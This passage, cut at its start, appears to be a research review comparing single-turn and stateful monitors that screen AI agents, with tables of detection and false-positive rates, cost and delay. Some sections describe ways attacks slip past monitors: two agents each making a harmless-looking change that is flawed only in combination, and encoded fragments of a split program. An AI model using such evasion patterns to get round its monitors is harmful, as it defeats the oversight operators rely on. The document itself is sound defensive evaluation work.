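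Results on other tasks don't show a clear difference between the screens either. In a browser test with the model Qwen3-235B, harmful requests succeeded 36% of the time without a defence, 10% with the single-turn screen and 9% with the auditor. The agents completed 49 of 52 benign tasks without a defence, 44 with the single-turn screen and 43 with the auditor. In a test of requests for malware, both screens cut the success rate from 11.2% to zero. Completed benign coding tasks fell from 24 of 50 to 22 with the single-turn screen and 17 with the auditor. The confidence intervals overlap heavily, so the lower count is weak evidence that the auditor does worse.

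The results were probably similar partly because a single action often contained the evidence. Hagag and colleagues point out that an edit that inserts dangerous code looks suspicious by itself, so the judge doesn't need a log to recognise it. The attacks also followed fixed templates. An attacker who adapted to the screens might leave less evidence in each edit, and a log could then matter more.

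The auditor's access to history did not lower the success rate of collusion attacks in this experiment, although one might expect history to help most there. Two agents each made a change that was harmless alone, and the flaw existed only when both changes were in place. The single-turn screen blocked almost nothing. The attack succeeded in 30% of runs with no defence, 30% with the single-turn screen and 34% with the auditor.

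The auditor kept a separate log for each agent, so the two changes never appeared together. The failure is therefore evidence against separate logs, but it doesn't show whether a shared log would work. It might not, since Hu and Wang's monitor received every fragment of a split program and still missed the attacks when it couldn't decode them. The sample is also small, and the interval for the single-turn screen's effect on collusion runs from a 14-point reduction to a 14-point increase.

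### A gated auditor for agent traces

Zhang and colleagues built a stateful auditor that inspects only the actions that a gate of fixed rules selects. Some rules match a single action, such as a certain kind of shell command. Others match a sequence, such as an agent reading sensitive data and later sending something out.

When a rule fires, the system holds the action and calls a language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. The model reads the task description, the agent's recent records and a description of the rule, then returns "benign", "suspicious" or "malicious". The system flags the agent after one malicious verdict or three suspicious ones. It then blocks the pending action and terminates the agent.

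A second copy of the model wrote the gate's rules and the audit prompt. It started from a broad rule and a generic prompt, looked at missed attacks and false alarms on a set of development runs, and proposed changes. Zhang and colleagues accepted a change only if it raised this score:

J = detection rate − false-positive rate − 0.1 × (audit cost / original audit cost)

They tested the result on recorded runs from OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of workplace tasks, with 81 unsafe runs and 68 safe ones.

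| Setup | Unsafe runs flagged | Safe runs flagged | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Untuned gate | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Tuned gate | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The tuned gate halved false positives, from 8 safe runs to 4, and flagged seven fewer unsafe runs. Part of the drop in false positives is probably because fewer audits give fewer chances to make a mistake. Detection was almost twice as high with the tuned gate as with the untuned one, although both auditors could read an agent's earlier actions.

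The low false-positive rate did not hold on a separate validation set, where it was 24.2%. Five of the eight false positives came from the rule that flags a run after three suspicious verdicts, and the rule added only two detections. Some of the safe runs repeatedly drew suspicious verdicts, and any running total adds up such repeated mistakes. The same rule worked well on the test set, where it added eight detections and one false positive.

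The study didn't test a judge that sees only one message at a time, so its results don't isolate the effect of the history. The closest version audits every action but ignores suspicious verdicts, however many there are. It flagged 61.7% of unsafe runs and 7.4% of safe ones, compared with 81.5% and 11.8% when three suspicious verdicts were enough to flag a run. But even in this version, the judge read the agent's earlier actions before each verdict. A proper comparison would give the same judge each action alone.

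Anthropic's safety filter refused to process some audit requests, mostly ones that contained malicious material, and Zhang and colleagues counted each refusal as a flag. For the tuned gate, 14 of the 59 detections depended only on a refusal. Without those 14 detections, the detection rate would be at least 55.6%. It could be higher, because the audit stopped at the refusal and any later verdicts are unknown.

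In two simulated pipelines, the tuned auditor flagged all 20 attacked runs and none of the 20 benign ones, but the benign runs were easy cases. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding benign runs with legitimate sensitive operations. A run in which the planner needs to delete a table, for example, would be a much better test.

### Pooling evidence across accounts

In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor for a company that serves many users. An ordinary monitor first scores each request together with its conversation. The stateful monitor then groups the request with similar ones from other accounts. If a group contains enough suspicious material, a language model reads the related conversations together and decides whether to refuse the request.

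The detection rate here is the share of misuse campaigns in which the monitor refused at least one harmful request. The false-positive rate is the share of benign conversations with a refusal. With 100 benign conversations for every harmful one, the stateful monitor detected 85.0% of campaigns at a false-positive rate of 4.30%. The monitor that scored one conversation at a time had a false-positive rate of 9.01% at the same detection rate. In a stream of 27,200 benign conversations, those rates amount to about 1,170 and 2,450 wrongly interrupted conversations, respectively.

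The stateful monitor also had an advantage at stricter settings, detecting 65.8% of campaigns at a false-positive rate of 1.47%, compared with 55% for the ordinary monitor. With only ten benign conversations per harmful one, the stateful monitor detected 81.1% to 87.2% of campaigns at false-positive rates of 2.35% to 3.09%, while the ordinary monitor detected 75.0% at 2.72%.

This is the strongest result in favor of using history in any of these studies, but the ordinary monitor reads the whole current conversation, so it is not a single-turn classifier. The experiment therefore measures the value of adding evidence from other conversations, which a pipeline with one user and a few agents may not have.

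An earlier version of the monitor also produced false positives because ambiguous examples stayed in a group's memory for too long and made later harmless requests look worse. Brown and colleagues responded by removing duplicates and showing the judge only the most suspicious examples.

### A history without the content

Gosmar and Dahl tested a behavioural check that keeps a history but doesn't analyse message content. They ran it on 100 synthetic conversations of 7 to 12 turns, alongside the four text patterns from their main test.

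| Type of conversation | Number | Flagged by text patterns | Flagged by behavioural check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack: repeated probing | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Attack: burst of messages | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Attack: gradual escalation | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Attack: switching senders | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Benign: long conversation | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Benign: repeated questions | 25 | 0 | 25 |

The behavioural check caught 40 of the 50 attacks, compared with 23 for the text patterns. Flagging a conversation when either detector fired caught all 50 attacks but kept the behavioural check's 25 false positives.

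The check's false-positive rate was 50% because half of the benign conversations in the test contained repeated questions. If 5% of a pipeline's legitimate conversations contained such repetition, the rate might be nearer 5%. In a pipeline where agents poll one another for updates all day, it could be close to 100%.

The text patterns produced no false positives here, but they flagged 10% of the more awkward benign messages in the main test. Gosmar and Dahl didn't run a language model on these conversations, so we don't know whether a judge that read the repeated questions would have cleared them. It would probably have cleared at least some.

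### The studies side by side

*DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) also reports a relevant test, although it covers people chatting with a model rather than messages between agents. The researchers trained a small recurrent network that updates a compressed summary of the conversation with each new message, and compared it with existing guards on 210 attempted jailbreaks and 800 benign conversations. The published recall and precision imply the false-positive rates in the last two rows of this table.

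| Study | Screen | Information seen | Attacks | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hagag and colleagues | Single-turn | One message or tool call | Success cut from 72% to 12% of runs | 28% of benign tasks; 27 blocks |
| Hagag and colleagues | Stateful | One agent's log | Success cut from 72% to 12% of runs | 31 blocks in 50 benign tasks |
| Zhang and colleagues | Every action audited | Task and one agent's recent records | 81.5% of unsafe runs detected | 11.8% of safe runs |
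| Zhang and colleagues | Tuned gate | The same, for selected actions | 72.8% of unsafe runs detected | 5.9% of safe runs; 24.2% on validation data |
| Brown and colleagues | Ordinary monitor | One conversation | 85.0% of campaigns detected | 9.01% of benign conversations |
| Brown and colleagues | Stateful monitor | Related conversations from many accounts | 85.0% of campaigns detected | 4.30% of benign conversations |
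| Gosmar and Dahl | Text patterns | One message | 46% of attack conversations detected | 0% of benign conversations |
| Gosmar and Dahl | Behavioural check | Timing, repetition and length | 80% of attack conversations detected | 50% of benign conversations |
| Albrethsen and colleagues | GPT-5 Nano as judge | Last five turns | 55% of jailbreaks detected | About 3.4% of benign conversations |
| Albrethsen and colleagues | Recurrent network | Summary of the conversation so far | 83% of jailbreaks detected | About 3.5% of benign conversations |

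Rows are best compared within a study, because the units, attacks and benign items all differ between studies. The effect of a false positive differs too. In ORBIT it usually leads to a retry, whereas Zhang and colleagues' system would terminate the agent.

### Why history helps in some designs

A record can help only if it contains the fact that separates an attack from legitimate work. Xu showed this with a version of the data-leak test in which nothing in the transcript distinguished leaking responses from clean ones. Lengthening the transcript from 2 turns to 64 left the monitors' accuracy at chance, between 49.6% and 50.3%. ORBIT's auditor had a similar problem with collusion, because its log lacked the other agent's half of the attack.

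Brown and colleagues found something similar. The rate of flags on harmful requests kept rising as related activity built up in other sessions, but within a single conversation it rose over the first few thousand tokens and then levelled off.

Even when the fact is in the record, the judge may fail to use it. Albrethsen and colleagues gave four language models either the whole conversation or only its last five turns, and measured F1:

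| Judge | Whole conversation | Last five turns |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.42 | 0.51 |

None of the four did better with more history. GPT-5 Nano is also the judge in ORBIT, so its trouble with long conversations may partly explain why ORBIT's auditor gained nothing from its log. This is a guess, since the tasks are very different and nobody has rerun ORBIT with a stronger judge.

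Not all monitors lose accuracy on long sessions. In a version of Xu's test where the monitors could detect the leak, two of seven were nearly perfect on short sessions and barely better than chance on long ones. An operator could not have predicted this drop from their scores on short sessions. Chen and colleagues found no loss of accuracy on longer sequences of tool calls. An operator would therefore have to test its chosen monitor on runs as long as the ones it will screen.

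The recurrent network avoids rereading the conversation, and it detected far more jailbreaks than GPT-5 Nano at about the same false-positive rate. But Albrethsen and colleagues trained it on 437,058 conversations, some from the same collections as the test conversations, though none were the same, while GPT-5 Nano was given only a prompt. They don't report results for a version of the network without memory, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from memory and how much from training.

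Conversation length can also make a stateful detector look better than it is. Mishra and colleagues found an extreme case in CoSafe, a dataset used to test such detectors. Every harmful conversation had three user turns and every harmless one had a single turn, so a detector could get a perfect score just by counting turns. In Albrethsen and colleagues' test, the jailbreaks had a median of 7 turns and the benign conversations a median of 4. A detector that raised its risk score with every turn would do fairly well on that test but badly on a long, legitimate run.

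Random variation also accounts for some of the differences. In the *Parallax* test of 50 legitimate actions, a language-model judge blocked four commands in one configuration and none in the other, even though both configurations sent those commands to the judge in the same way. *Parallax* attributes this to the judge giving different answers on different runs. The difference of four blocks in 50 actions is 8 percentage points, which is larger than the gap between many of the screens compared here.

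### Cost and delay

A stateful auditor that rereads its full log gets expensive as the run goes on. Suppose a run has n messages of L tokens each. A single-turn classifier reads nL tokens in total, ignoring its instructions. An auditor that rereads everything for each new message reads:

L + 2L + … + nL = n(n + 1)L / 2

In a run of 20 messages of 200 tokens each, the classifier reads 4,000 tokens in total, while an auditor that rereads the whole history at each message, as ORBIT's does, reads 42,000. For 100 messages, the totals are 20,000 and about 1 million. Showing the auditor only recent messages keeps the number of tokens per message steady, but the auditor may then miss an old approval. Providers can also store and reuse text they have already processed. When Zhang and colleagues audited every action, 21,100 of the 47,800 tokens per run were reused in this way.

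Auditing less often also saves tokens. Zhang and colleagues' tuned gate used 69% fewer tokens than a full audit. BRA-Audit, from Wang and colleagues, prioritizes agents that have long gone unchecked and whose output feeds much of the later work. On their coordination benchmark, it used 54,500 tokens per task, including the agents' own work, compared with 65,800 for a method that checks agents in every round. The average scores were close (0.82 and 0.84). Wang and colleagues don't report false positives, so it isn't clear whether fewer audits also meant fewer false alarms.

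The delay depends mostly on the model that does the judging. These are average times per message or turn, except for the first two rows, which give the time that 95% of messages stayed under:

| Screen | Uses history? | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | No | 0.035 ms |
| Behavioural check | Yes | 0.060 ms |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | No | 4 ms |
| Recurrent network | Yes | 19 ms |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | Yes | 125 ms |
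| GPT-5 Nano | Yes | 317 ms |
| Gemma 4 12B on a laptop | Hardly any | 9,470 ms |

Gosmar and Dahl measured the text patterns, the behavioural check and Gemma on a laptop. Albrethsen and colleagues measured the others, mostly on a data-centre chip, and their time for GPT-5 Nano includes network delay. Despite the large hardware differences, the table shows that keeping a history can add almost no time, while running a large model on every message is slow. If a pipeline holds each of 20 messages until the verdict arrives, GPT-5 Nano would add about 6 seconds to the run and Gemma on the laptop would add more than 3 minutes.

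Brown and colleagues limit the delay by calling the second judge only when a group of conversations looks suspicious. About 99% of requests took little longer than with the ordinary monitor. The rest wait for the second judge, including any harmless ones that resemble suspicious traffic.

Slow screening can stop legitimate work even when the classifier makes no mistakes. In an ORBIT test where agents divided up software tasks under a time limit, the single-turn judge was so slow that the agents got only about 40% of their turns. Hagag and colleagues had to exclude those runs from the results.
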